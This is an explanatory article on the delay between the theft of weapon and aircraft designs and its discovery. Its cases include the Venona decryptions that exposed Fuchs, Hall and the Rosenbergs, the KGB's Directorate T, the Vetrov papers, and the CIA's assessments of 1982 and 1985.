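# How long victims took to discover theft of weapon and aircraft designs

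## What it means to discover that a design was stolen

A design is stolen when someone copies, without the owner's permission, the information needed to build a product, such as drawings, specifications, test results, software or manufacturing instructions. When the product is a weapon or an aircraft, the thief often works for a rival state. Well-known examples include Soviet spying inside the wartime atomic bomb project, Soviet collection of Western technology in the 1970s, employees passing on papers from aircraft companies, and break-ins to the networks of contractors on the F-35 fighter. Victims may not learn of a theft for years. The discovery lag is the time from the first theft of a design to the victim's first sound knowledge of the theft.

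Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having trained it. Copying the files leaves the owner's model working as before, so the owner may be as slow to notice the theft as an aircraft company whose drawings a thief has photographed.

### Why nothing goes missing

An English case of the 1970s distinguished taking an object from taking the information written on it. A civil engineering student obtained his upcoming examination paper, read it and put it back, as the law firm Macfarlanes recounts in *Stop thief*. Prosecutors charged him with stealing the questions, but a magistrate dismissed the charge and the appeal judges agreed. According to *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (1978), a newspaper report of the ruling, Mr Justice Smith accepted that the paper was property but found no property in the questions, and noted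 that the student had never intended to keep the paper. The university lost only the assurance that no candidate knew the questions.

American prosecutors met a similar difficulty. Their main statute against moving stolen property between states dated from the 1930s and covered "goods, wares, or merchandise", and in 1991 a federal appeals court held that a physical item was essential. In *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996), a report on a bill to close the gap, the House Judiciary Committee wrote that a person could load hundreds of pages onto a diskette and carry it out in a coat pocket. The original "never leaves the control of the rightful owner", the committee wrote, but the copying effectively destroys its value to the owner. The law Congress passed that year therefore lists copying, sketching, photographing and downloading among the ways to steal a trade secret. Memorising also counts,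 according to the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, *Theft of Commercial Trade Secrets*.

Those laws concern punishment, but the same physical facts affect discovery. A company can find out that an aircraft is missing by counting its aircraft, but counting its drawings won't reveal a copy in another country. The theft doesn't disrupt the engineers' work, the prototype's flights or the production schedule. Evidence has to come from the thief's dealings with whoever receives the copy, from what the recipient later builds, or from a record of the copying, which won't exist if the thief memorised the drawings.

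The thief also has good reason to keep quiet. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled an attacker who holds some means of getting into a target's computers, which may be a software flaw or an insider. They define the Stealth of that means, S, as the probability that it will still be usable in the next period (a year, say) if the attacker uses it now. For an attacker who uses it at every opportunity, their equation for its total value reduces to

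V = G / (1 − wS)

where G is the average gain from one use and w is a discount on gains that come a period later. With G at 3.5 and w at 0.9, a Stealth of 0.1 makes the access worth 3.85, and a Stealth of 0.8 makes it worth 12.5. The attacker takes no more on any single occasion. All the extra value comes from being able to return, which in the case of a design means returning for the revised drawings, the test reports and the next model.

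An attacker can sometimes keep its access even after being discovered. Axelrod and Iliev point out that targets frequently discovered the Chinese army's computer espionage, but that it continued because many targets had poor defences or had not installed fixes for known flaws. Still, an attacker would prefer that the victim not know.

Extortionists have to contact their victims to collect a ransom. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins for its clients, found that the attackers themselves notified the target in 44% of ransomware cases. A state that has copied the drawings of a fighter aircraft has no such reason to contact the victim.

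### The dates in a theft

Accounts of a stolen design tend to give one date for its discovery. At least seven dates matter, and writers easily take one for another:

- First theft: the thief copies some part of the design for the first time.
- Last theft: the thief copies something for the final time. Until then the leak is still running.
- First suspicion: someone on the victim's side begins to think that a theft may have happened.
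- Sound knowledge: the victim has evidence good enough to settle that someone stole the design, even if it cannot name the thief.
- Identification: the victim knows who took the design.
- Scoping: the victim works out what the thief took. This is a stretch of work with an end date, and some victims never reach the end.
- Public disclosure: outsiders learn of the theft.

They can happen in a different order. A government may arrest a spy over one set of papers and learn only from the confession that the same person had copied an aircraft design ten years earlier. In that case, the government identified the thief before it had sound knowledge of that theft.

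Official definitions of a compromise often include suspected as well as known exposure. The Department of Defense's *Damage Assessments* (1991), an instruction on espionage cases, defines a compromise as the "known or suspected exposure" of classified material to an unauthorised person. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Damage Assessments*, a directive for the American intelligence agencies, likewise requires an assessment after an "actual or suspected" compromise. An agency that wants to limit harm is right to act before it has proof, but this wording makes delay harder to measure, because the date of a "compromise report" may be when the agency only suspected a theft.

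The same Department of Defense instruction also sets a stricter test, under which a compromise investigation becomes a "significant" incident once there is a reasonable belief that the material has reached a hostile foreign entity. Sound knowledge, which the discovery lag requires, is a somewhat higher standard. It requires evidence that leaves no plausible innocent explanation, such as a copy of the drawing in a courier's luggage, a message that quotes it, a confession, or a log of the transfer. Whether evidence meets this standard will sometimes be a matter of judgement. Hindsight makes that judgement harder, because a worried memorandum looks like a discovery once the theft is proved, while similar memoranda about designs that nobody stole go unnoticed.

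Computer security specialists separate the dates more carefully. VERIS, a shared vocabulary for recording security incidents, has separate entries for the initial compromise of a system, the first removal of data, the organisation's discovery of the incident, and containment. An intruder may spend weeks inside a network before taking anything. Dwell time, the usual measure in that field, counts the days from entry to detection, whereas the discovery lag starts at the theft. According to LexBlog, figures from legal practice also cover the time after discovery that it takes to contain the incident, complete the investigation and notify the people affected.

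Determining what was stolen can take far longer than noticing the theft. The Department of Defense says a damage assessment is normally a long-term effort that follows the prosecution, so an authoritative list of what a spy took may not exist until well after the trial. Under the intelligence directive, assessors are to establish how long the compromise lasted and whether a foreign power was involved, so the date of the first theft and the thief's identity may both still be unresolved when the assessment begins.

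Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy malware, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. A victim in that position can prove that an intruder was there but cannot find out how they got in. If it can date only a later theft and not the first, the time it calculates between theft and discovery is a minimum.

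Public disclosure is the least reliable guide, because the victim often controls it and has reasons to wait. The intelligence directive forbids damage assessments that unduly interfere with a criminal investigation. Companies fear that a trial will expose the secret further, and the House Judiciary Committee wrote protective court orders into its bill for that reason. A victim that learned of the theft by secret means also has to protect those means. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated spies and cracked codes as resources that a government usually cannot exploit without some risk of revealing them. A government that has read a thief's messages faces that risk if it makes an arrest or an announcement.

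### One theft, three lags

The discovery lag is the time from the first theft to the date of sound knowledge. A hypothetical case shows how much the lag can change if that definition isn't followed.

In year 0 an employee of an aircraft company photographs the drawing of a wing joint and sends the film abroad. In year 3 one of the company's engineers sees a picture of a foreign aircraft with a very similar joint and writes a memo about it. The resemblance proves little, because the foreign designers may have reached the same solution independently or measured the joint on an aircraft they had bought. In year 5 the police arrest a courier and find a print of the drawing with the company's stamp on it. In year 9 a newspaper publishes the story.

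For the same theft, a historian who relies on the engineer's memorandum will report a lag of three years, one who uses the police file will report five, and one who has only the newspaper will report nine. By the definition above, the lag is five years, even if the company does not learn the employee's name until year 7.

Suppose instead that the employee had kept photographing drawings until year 4. The discovery lag would still be five years, but counting from the last theft would reduce it to one year and make the company look more vigilant than it was.

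The definition also depends on whose knowledge counts. In 34% of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first heard of the break-in from an outsider. A theft counts as discovered only when the victim knows of it, even if someone else knew earlier. Military designs complicate this, because a government may own the design while a contractor holds the drawings. Both are victims, and they can learn of the theft at different times.

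### The means of discovery

Victims have found out about stolen designs in four main ways:

- Reading the thief's messages: the victim intercepts and deciphers reports that mention or quote the stolen material.
- A defector or a linked arrest: someone from the other side reveals the theft, or the investigation of one spy leads to another.
- The victim's own monitoring or an outside warning: guards, auditors or network logs reveal the copying, or another organisation reports it.
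- The appearance of a copy: the rival displays, sells or uses something that resembles the victim's design.

How long victims take to discover a theft depends largely on how they discover it. A network alarm can sound while the thief is still transferring the files. A defector comes over when personal circumstances allow, regardless of when the theft took place. A copy cannot appear until the rival has built it, which for an aircraft takes years even with the stolen drawings.

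### What the victim cannot do in the meantime

Most remedies begin only after the victim discovers the theft, because until then nobody knows they are needed. The Department of Defense defines damage control as the action that a military body takes immediately after it discovers a loss. *Actual or Potential Compromise of Classified Information*, a chapter of security regulations, likewise calls for steps to reduce the harm once a compromise "is known to have occurred".

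A victim can respond by changing the design. If the stolen drawings show how a radar works or where an airframe is weak, the rival can start on a countermeasure at once, while the owner keeps building the version the rival has studied. A change may cost far more after the factory has delivered a hundred aircraft than while the design is still on paper. Hughes (2015), in slides for a defence engineering conference, described a Pentagon policy of using damage assessments of cyber theft to inform weapons requirements and acquisition, and listed faster discovery among the aims. Engineers also need to know what was taken, because if they know only that an intruder was in the network, they cannot tell which parts to alter.

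The victim also cannot stop the leak until it discovers the theft. In the invented case, if the employee keeps photographing drawings until year 4, discovery in year 1 would have prevented three years of theft. If the thief made a single copy and left, early discovery would not prevent any further copying, but the company could stop paying to guard a secret that its rival already has.

The victim will also misjudge its rival's progress. A government that believes its competitor must do all the research itself will expect the competing weapon later than it will arrive, and will plan its own budgets and deployments around the wrong date. This error can last for many years after the leak ends, and it does harm even if the thief took everything in one afternoon. Discovering part of the theft may leave much of the error uncorrected, because a government that knows of one stolen drawing may still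 assume that the rest of the design is safe.

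## Reading the thief's messages: Venona and the atomic spies

Soviet spies stole much of the work of the Manhattan Project, the American and British project that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, while every original paper stayed in its file. Benson and Warner (1996), in *Venona*, a volume of intelligence documents with a history of the case, name three Soviet sources at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Couriers took the sources' material to the Soviet consulate in New York, where undercover officers of the KGB (the Soviet intelligence service, which then went by other names) reported to Moscow by telegram. American codebreakers later read some of those telegrams in a project called Venona, and in 1949 the telegrams led investigators to the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

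### What the authorities noticed during the war

American security services detected Soviet espionage well before anyone could read the telegrams. In April 1943 the FBI was watching Steve Nelson, a senior Communist Party official in California, when a Soviet consular officer named Vassili Zarubin visited him. Agents listened in, and it was obvious to them from the conversation that Zarubin was an important intelligence officer. They followed him until he left the country in 1944 and catalogued hundreds of contacts and leads. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, allegedly first learned of the Manhattan Project when Nelson inadvertently revealed it in spring 1943.

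In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous letter, typed in Russian, that named Zarubin and ten other KGB officers in North America. Agents judged it genuine and largely accurate, and increased their surveillance. But according to Benson and Warner, the FBI apparently did not share the letter with other agencies until after the war, and it did not try to recruit the officers named. The Roosevelt administration did not want to antagonise the Soviet Union, which was an ally. When an American intelligence service bought Soviet code papers from Finnish officers in late 1944, the Secretary of State insisted on returning the papers to the Soviets.

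So the authorities knew that Soviet officers were spying and were interested in the bomb project. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk who defected in Ottawa, confirmed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the project. In September 1941 the KGB's London chief had reported Britain's decision to build a bomb, so the discovery lag for the project as a whole was about four years. None of these leads had brought investigators to Fuchs or the other sources at Los Alamos while they worked there, so the government knew there was a leak but not who was responsible or how much they had passed on.

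### How the telegrams became readable

The US already had the evidence against those sources. Soviet officers sent bulky documents home by diplomatic pouch, but they sent telegrams over commercial lines, and from 1939 the US Army collected copies, which it could not read. On 1 February 1943 the Army's codebreaking centre at Arlington Hall, Virginia, set up a small team to try to decipher them. Colonel Carter Clarke, who ordered the work, seems to have worried mainly that Moscow might make a separate peace with Germany. The team did not know that some of the telegrams came from spies.

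A KGB clerk encrypted a message in two steps. The clerk replaced each word or phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook, then added digits from a one-time pad, a booklet of random numbers that only the sender and Moscow were supposed to have. The clerk added each pair of digits separately, without carrying. If the codebook number for "battleship" was 0950 and the pad supplied 7386, the telegram contained 7236. Depending on the pad page, 7236 could stand for any word in the codebook, so an eavesdropper could learn nothing from it as long as nobody used the same page twice.

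For a few months in early 1942, the Soviet centre that made the pads printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads. In a once-secret history, NSA (1995), the National Security Agency, which inherited the project, puts this down to the pressure of the German advance. A page in the KGB's pad in New York might also be in the pad of the Soviet purchasing commission in Washington, which handled war supplies. When two clerks used the same page, the pad digits cancelled out:

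c₁ = p₁ + k

c₂ = p₂ + k

c₁ − c₂ = p₁ − p₂

Here p is the codebook number, k the pad digits and c the number in the telegram. Suppose the purchasing commission also used 7386 to disguise 4127, which gives 1403. Without borrowing, 7236 minus 1403 is 6833, and so is 0950 minus 4127. The analyst still knows neither codebook number, but can work out one from a correct guess at the other.

Samuel Chew, a former professor of English, found in 1945 that trade messages listed goods and quantities in a regular order, with totals that served as a check. This made their text easier to guess. Once analysts had worked out the text, they could subtract it from the enciphered message to recover the pad digits, then remove the same digits from the KGB telegram. NSA notes that some would call Chew's discovery the most important contribution to the break.

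The codebreakers first had to find the matching pages among tens of thousands of telegrams. Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the duplication within the trade traffic in autumn 1943. The codebreakers could not break into the KGB's own telegrams until the KGB changed its procedure on 1 May 1944 and stopped disguising the clue to the pad page. Cecil Phillips and colleagues at Arlington Hall noticed this in November 1944 and used it to find hundreds of pages that the KGB shared with the trade mission. Moscow may have ordered the change because a White House aide, Lauchlin Currie, had apparently warned Soviet contacts, wrongly, that the Americans were about to break a code.

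At the end of 1944, Arlington Hall had about 150,000 Soviet diplomatic and trade messages and had read none of them. Only about a tenth were encrypted with a reused one-time pad page, so the rest could not be decrypted.

Removing the pad digits left a string of codebook numbers whose meanings were unknown. Meredith Gardner, a linguist who had taught German and Spanish at the University of Akron, rebuilt the codebook without seeing a copy. NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of the same history, traces his work through his notes. When he began in mid-1946, his colleagues had uncovered about 2,000 codebook numbers, half of them doubtful, and had found meanings for about 20. He inferred meanings from how often a number occurred and where it appeared in a message. In August his superiors moved him to Bulgarian messages for three months. Within two weeks of his return in November, he had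 proposed 86 new meanings, 82 of which proved right, bringing the total to about 200 out of 10,000.

In mid-December he solved the table that clerks used to spell out English words and names missing from the codebook. A week later, on 20 December 1946, he read part of a telegram that the New York office had sent on 2 December 1944. It listed scientists "working on the problem", among them Hans Bethe, Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller. The Army had held the telegram for just over two years.

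The list alarmed Army intelligence. It showed that Soviet intelligence was following the work, but it was weak evidence that the Soviets had copied the design. It also included a "Werner Eisenberg", presumably the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, who had no part in the American project. The earlier part of the telegram, where the officers might have named their source, was unreadable.

### From cover names to people

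Even a fully decoded telegram rarely contained a spy's real name, because the KGB gave its sources cover names and sometimes changed them. To identify the spies, codebreakers needed personnel files, travel records and people to interview, all of which the FBI had.

Clarke hinted at the breakthrough to the FBI's liaison officer around September 1947 and asked for a list of known Soviet cover names. The FBI sent about 200, few of which appeared in the telegrams. Full-time cooperation began only on 19 October 1948, when FBI agent Robert Lamphere met Gardner at Arlington Hall. That was 22 months after Gardner read the scientists' names. Much of the delay was due to secrecy. Gardner's superiors restricted what he could share even with colleagues on the same project, and the Army could not include the material in its usual reports without revealing the source.

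Lamphere and Gardner compared what the telegrams revealed about a source with what the FBI could learn about real people. Dates of travel or of a new posting were especially useful. A telegram of January 1945 reported that a source called SIMA had transferred to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington, and Lamphere recalled that the date of the move established that she was Judith Coplon, a young analyst there. A few cases needed no matching. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, notes that the telegram in which the KGB first assigned a cover name sometimes survived in readable form, which made the identity certain.

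Fuchs was harder to identify. The New York office had mentioned a scientist code-named REST, and later CHARLES, in telegrams from 15 June to 14 November 1944. Analysts broke most of them in 1948 and 1949. One telegram quoted a scientific paper from the project, and the FBI found that Fuchs had written it. An Arlington Hall official's notes from late 1949 date the identification to 25 August, while Benson and Warner place it in September. Lamphere sent Gardner a memorandum on Fuchs on 26 September, three days after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test. The British then questioned Fuchs, who confessed on 24 January 1950.

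The secret American paper quoted in the KGB telegram is much stronger evidence than the list of names. It meets the standard of sound knowledge because there is no innocent explanation for its presence there. Strictly, the government discovered this theft when analysts had read enough of the telegram to recognise the paper, somewhat before they identified REST as Fuchs.

After Fuchs, investigators relied on confessions as much as codebreaking. His statements to interrogators led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, whom agents arrested in Philadelphia on 22 May 1950. Lamphere had suspected since February that a source called CALIBRE was an enlisted soldier at Los Alamos. Further decoding and Gold's information pointed to David Greenglass, who confessed on 15 June and implicated his brother-in-law, a New York engineer named Julius Rosenberg. The FBI questioned Rosenberg the next day and arrested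 him on 17 July.

The telegrams contained a striking clue to Rosenberg, but it was not enough to identify him until Greenglass's confession led the FBI to him. In the summer of 1947 Gardner had reported on a source called LIBERAL, previously ANTENNA, whose wife, Ethel, was 29 and had been married for about five years. In late 1949 Arlington Hall still considered another man, Joel Barr, a possible LIBERAL. On 23 June 1950, a week after Greenglass had named Rosenberg, Lamphere still listed the cover name as unidentified. He matched it to Rosenberg four days later.

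### How long each identification took

The lag for each person depends on the starting date. The telegram dates are exact, but spying usually began earlier, and the first dates in this table are the approximate ones historians commonly give.

| Person | First known espionage | Telegram | Identification | From first espionage | From telegram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941, in Britain | 15 June 1944 | 25 August 1949 | about 8 years | 5 years 2 months |
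| Gold | mid-1930s (industrial secrets); early 1944 (atomic papers) | 15 June 1944, on Fuchs | 22 May 1950 (arrest) | about 15 years; about 6 years | 5 years 11 months |
| Greenglass | late 1944 | 13 December 1944 | 15 June 1950 (confession) | about 5½ years | 5 years 6 months |
| Rosenberg | 1942 | 27 November 1944 | 27 June 1950 | about 8 years | 5 years 7 months |
| Hall | October 1944 | November 1944 | January 1950 | 5 years 3 months | 5 years 2 months |

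Theodore Hall, in the last row, was a young physicist at Los Alamos whose case took a different course.

The five lags measured from the telegrams all fall between five and six years, but they are not independent evidence of a typical delay. The telegrams come from the same seven months of 1944, and the same few people decoded them in the same order. Gold, Greenglass and Rosenberg were also caught one after another once Fuchs had talked. The last column mostly measures how long Arlington Hall took to break one codebook and find an investigator to use it. The lags from first espionage vary more because the spies started at different times and the codebreaking exposed them at about the same time.

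Most of the delay in identifying Fuchs was the roughly four years that passed before analysts broke his telegrams. Once Lamphere was working full time, identification took ten months. The table gives the date of identification, so it somewhat overstates the discovery lag when analysts could tell that a theft had occurred before they could name the thief.

### How much the codebreakers could read

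According to NSA's published account of Venona, analysts could read 1.8% of the KGB telegrams sent from New York to Moscow in 1942, 15% in 1943 and 49% in 1944. Its figure for 1945, 1.5%, is for telegrams from Washington to Moscow. Accounts of Venona often list all four percentages together as the share of KGB telegrams that analysts could read, so part of the apparent drop in 1945 comes from the switch between offices. Analysts did read some New York telegrams from January 1945, including the one about Coplon's transfer.

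These shares largely determined a spy's risk of exposure. If a source appears in n telegrams, and analysts can read each with probability p, the chance that they read at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Most of the still-unidentified cover names in the New York traffic appear three times or fewer, so three is a reasonable number to try.

| Telegrams to Moscow | Share readable | Chance of reading at least one of three |
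|---|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1.8% | 5% |
| New York, 1943 | 15% | 39% |
| New York, 1944 | 49% | 87% |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5% | 4% |

On this estimate, a source whom the New York officers mentioned three times in 1944 ran about sixteen times the risk of one mentioned three times in 1942. The difference came from the duplicate pages, which were rare in the New York pads of 1942 and common by 1944, not from the spy's skill or the laboratory's guards.

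The formula is too simple because it treats each telegram as an independent draw, when readable telegrams came in clusters. All 36 readable Washington telegrams of 1945 date from March and June, and six of them concern the British diplomat Donald Maclean. A source who was busy in those two months was far more exposed than the 4% implies, while one who was busy in April instead was safe.

The time to discovery also depended on when a telegram was sent. The telegrams of 1942 and 1943 used an older and more difficult codebook, which analysts did not break until 1953 and 1954, so the evidence against a spy who appeared only in those telegrams stayed unreadable for at least a decade. Some telegrams took much longer to read. One from June 1943 describes a source who was taking an Italian course in Virginia and would leave for Britain by mid-July. The source was probably William Weisband, a Soviet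 agent whose Army travel records fit the description and who later worked at Arlington Hall. Benson and Warner note that NSA did not translate the telegram in full until 1979, twelve years after Weisband's death.

Analysts could read none of the roughly 125 telegrams that the KGB's San Francisco office sent in 1941 and 1942, and nothing from Los Angeles. The San Francisco telegrams they could read, from other years, contain only one obvious reference to atomic espionage, although NSA says other sources confirm that it took place in the area in 1942 and 1943. The telegrams were nearly useless in California, and the government's early warning there came from surveillance, including the FBI's eavesdropping on Nelson and Zarubin. The telegrams did expose the New York network's scientists, whom surveillance had missed.

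Even when analysts could read a telegram, they could not always identify the people in it. Lamphere's study of 23 June 1950, seven years into the work, listed 64 cover names with a firm or tentative identification and 206 without one. Both groups include people who were not spies, such as Soviet officials and American politicians, so the proportion is not a detection rate. By the end, analysts had read at least part of about 3,000 telegrams and identified over 200 people with links to Soviet intelligence, according to *VENONA*, a short NSA summary in the Cryptologic Almanac. They never identified PERS, a source on the bomb project. In 2009 the historians Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, in *Spies*, identified him from KGB files as Russell McNutt, an engineer who worked on the project's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

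### Theodore Hall

Hall was 18 when the Manhattan Project recruited him from Harvard in 1944. At Los Alamos he worked on experiments for implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's method of squeezing plutonium with explosives. That October he went home to New York on leave for his nineteenth birthday, walked into the offices of a Soviet trading company and asked for a contact. He gave the man he met a report on the laboratory, its scientists and the basic science of the bomb. Later he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. A Harvard friend, Saville Sax, carried messages for him.

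In November 1944 the New York office told Moscow about the approach. Hall did not yet have a cover name, so the officers spelled out his real name and Sax's in the telegram. They later called him MLAD, from a Slavic root meaning "young". Hall had reported on the scientists, so he is a plausible source for the list in the telegram that Gardner read in December 1946, but the readable part of that telegram does not confirm this.

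The Army removed Hall from secret work long before it knew what he had done. In June 1946 it revoked his security clearance after finding left-wing publications in his mail and a letter from his British sister-in-law, who had jokingly asked for one of his big bangs for Guy Fawkes Day. By then he had already passed on the design, but the Army did not suspect him of spying and discharged him honourably.

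Analysts recovered the telegram naming Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, by January 1950, a little over five years after the New York office sent it. Because it gave his name, no one had to identify him from clues such as travel dates or a wife's first name. The telegram was a KGB officer's own report of Hall's recruitment, in some respects better evidence than the government had against Fuchs. FBI agents questioned Hall in March 1951, but he confessed to nothing, and prosecutors never charged him.

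Benson and Warner think Hall was probably not prosecuted because prosecutors could not have made a case without exposing the codebreaking. OSTI gives the same explanation and adds that the government lacked enough other evidence. Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, also believed that a court would reject the telegrams as hearsay. The journalist Dave Lindorff, who obtained Hall's FBI file in 2021, has argued that the Air Force also hindered the case because Hall's brother Edward was its leading missile engineer. That may have discouraged the investigators, but the problem of evidence would have remained. The confessions of Fuchs, Gold and Greenglass allowed prosecutors to keep the telegrams out of court.

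The KGB learned of the codebreaking despite the secrecy. Weisband had watched Gardner extract the list of scientists in 1946. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, had learned by late September 1949 that investigators believed CHARLES was Fuchs. In October, by several accounts, Moscow began to warn American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee. Military and intelligence leaders still kept the work secret, mostly from other Americans, because they thought any advantage in codebreaking was too valuable to give up during the Korean War.

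The government released the telegrams in July 1995, more than fifty years after Hall's first report to the KGB and forty-five years after learning about him. Hall was by then a retired biophysicist in Cambridge, England. In 1997 he came close to admitting that the telegram was accurate, and in a television interview the following year he said that he had decided to give atomic secrets to the Russians.

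## Defectors and linked arrests: Soviet collection programs and company insiders

Western governments learned of the Soviet thefts of the 1970s mostly from Soviet-bloc intelligence officers who changed sides and from spies whose arrests led investigators to other spies. Historians know of no break into Soviet intelligence telegrams of that decade comparable to Venona. The richest source was Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who began passing his department's papers to French intelligence in 1981.

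### Directorate T and the suspicions of the 1970s

In 1970 the Soviet leadership created a new KGB department, Directorate T, to steal science and technology, because Soviet industry lagged well behind the West in computers and electronics. The KGB used the name Line X for the directorate's officers abroad.

Soviet collectors worked from requests. An engineer in the aviation ministry, for example, would ask for the documents on a Western radar. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which oversaw Soviet weapons production, compiled such requests into a list, set aside money for them, and divided the list among the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the East European services and several civilian bodies. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the commission approved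 more than 50,000 rubles, roughly $140,000, for documents on the American space shuttle's control system. Every year it reported to the Soviet leadership on what the collectors had obtained and how much research this had saved.

Almost nobody in Washington knew about this system. Weiss, an economist who worked on the White House's National Security Council staff, recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that in the early 1970s the intelligence agencies had no instructions to look for such thefts and few if any sources on them. A few officials grew suspicious after watching Soviet delegations. One visitor to a Boeing plant had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another group got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm as well, too late for the Defense Department to object. In 1973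 the Soviets offered to buy 50 Lockheed transport aircraft if the company would build a complete aircraft factory in the Soviet Union. They made Boeing a similar offer and used the bidding to gather technical data.

When Weiss and his colleagues asked for help, officials replied that they had no sources and no evidence of an overall plan. Weiss rightly complains that a lack of evidence does not make a suspicion false, but the officials also had reason for doubt. Much of what the delegations did was legal, and none of these incidents showed that anyone had copied a particular design. The suspicion looks better founded now because Vetrov's papers confirmed it.

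Better information arrived later in the decade, when the CIA under President Carter began reporting that Western computers were ending up in Soviet defence plants. In the late 1970s a former East European intelligence officer described how his service bought restricted equipment through dummy companies in Western Europe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), by 1981 Western leaders had known for years that some theft was going on but had not imagined its scale. Documenting the program therefore took eleven years, from the founding of Directorate T to Vetrov's papers, though victims had noticed some of the individual thefts sooner and others had begun well before 1970.

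### Vetrov's papers

Vetrov was an engineer whom the KGB sent to Paris in 1965 to obtain technology. In the summer of 1970 he drove drunk into a light pole and called a French friend, Jacques Prévost, to help him hide the accident from the Soviet embassy. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) explains that Prévost, an executive at the electronics company Thomson-CSF, also worked with the DST, France's counterespionage service. Vetrov went home at the end of 1970. His new job in Directorate T was to evaluate what Line X officers sent to Moscow, which let him see results from all over the world.

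He did nothing with that knowledge for about ten years. In 1980 he contacted Prévost and offered to spy for the DST. He avoided France's foreign intelligence service because he believed the KGB had penetrated it. From spring 1981 he passed documents to the wife of a French military attaché by exchanging shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market. He never asked for money or a new life in the West. Oleson attributes his decision to frustration with the Soviet system and possibly a grudge, which one DST officer traced to his stalled career.

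In July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source, whom the French had code-named Farewell. Farewell's material came to 4,000 documents by Weiss's count and some 4,000 pages by Oleson's. It included lists of what Soviet industry wanted, reports on what the collectors had obtained, and the goals they had not met. It also identified more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB posts abroad and gave more than 100 leads to the people who supplied those officers. Many of the documents were Western technical reports that still carried their date and place of origin, which helped investigators work out who had leaked them.

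Victims normally have to reconstruct a theft from their own damaged or incomplete records, but in this case Soviet officials had already listed what they had taken, what it was for and what it had saved them. Sources give different success rates for the collection. Weiss says that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the 1985 assessment says that Soviet collectors met about a third of the VPK's requirements, wholly or in part, each year. The two figures probably measure different things, because Line X was only one of the collectors and could fill one year's unmet requests the next year.

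Vetrov missed a meeting in February 1982. He had stabbed his mistress in a parked car and killed a man who came to the window. Oleson and Weiss place the attack early that year, while *Air & Space Forces Magazine* dates it to November. Vetrov was in prison for murder for some time before the KGB understood that he was a French agent. In Oleson's account, he gave himself away in a careless letter to his wife. According to the magazine, his mistress helped investigators discover that he was a spy. Either way, a crime unconnected with spying led the KGB to learn that its secrets had leaked.

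The Western allies delayed acting on some of the names. In January 1982, Weiss proposed to the CIA's director that the agency use the shopping lists to supply Line X with products designed to fail. This required leaving some of Line X's channels open. Oleson repeats a story that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline, but notes that scholars dispute it and that little evidence from the time supports it. The expulsions came later, with France sending home 47 Soviet officials in 1983. Weiss puts the total of officers and sources expelled or compromised at about 200.

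### The assessments of 1982 and 1985

The CIA published its findings in April 1982, in a report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). A secret version, the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), is dated two months earlier. The public report does not mention Vetrov, whom the Western services still had good reason to protect.

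The report's clearest finding on aircraft concerned the C-5A, a giant American military transport. Soviet designers had "ordered" documents on Western aircraft and received them within a few months. These included plans and drawings from early in the C-5A's development, which the CIA said had contributed to a new Soviet cargo aircraft. The C-5A first flew in 1968, so the theft probably took place in the 1960s, before Directorate T existed. The American public heard of it about fourteen years later at the earliest. The report does not give the date the government found out, so the discovery lag could have been much shorter.

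The CIA was more cautious about other aircraft. It thought that stolen or purchased technology had "probably" speeded up the development of two Soviet transports, the Il-76 and the Il-86, but noted that neither was an identical copy of an American type. It concluded that Western technology had almost certainly helped make Soviet missiles more accurate, but that technology included precision grinding machines the Soviets had bought legally. The report covers theft, lawful trade and open publications together, so its totals are not a count of stolen designs.

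An update followed in September 1985 under the name of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but the CIA seems to have written it. Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy with a note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, in which he remarked that the recipient might find the graphics and style familiar. The update's statistics could only have come from inside the Soviet system. Between 1976 and 1980, collectors satisfied more than 3,500 requirements and brought in over 400,000 documents and 30,000 pieces of equipment. In the early 1980s, more than 5,000 military research projects benefited each year.

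About 90% of the documents were unclassified, many of them available from public databases and conferences. The Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners were involved in about 90% of the acquisitions that Soviet officials rated most significant.

The update's best example for aircraft is the F-18's fire-control radar, which finds targets and guides the fighter's weapons to them. Soviet engineers used documents on it as the technical basis for radars that let their latest fighters detect and attack aircraft flying below them, close to the ground. They borrowed methods of designing components, mapping terrain and processing signals, and estimated that this saved five years of development and research worth $55 million. The update acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to enhance their role, but it still considers the totals somewhat low.

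The thefts also distorted American planning. In 1977 the Carter administration decided against producing the B-1 bomber, and officials argued that it would struggle to survive against a new Soviet airborne radar of this kind. After the update came out, Weisskopf (1985) reported in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S* that Soviet technicians were adapting American documents to build the radar at the time of the decision. The officials knew that the radar was coming but not that American engineering was speeding its development, so they could not have judged from Soviet research alone how soon it would arrive.

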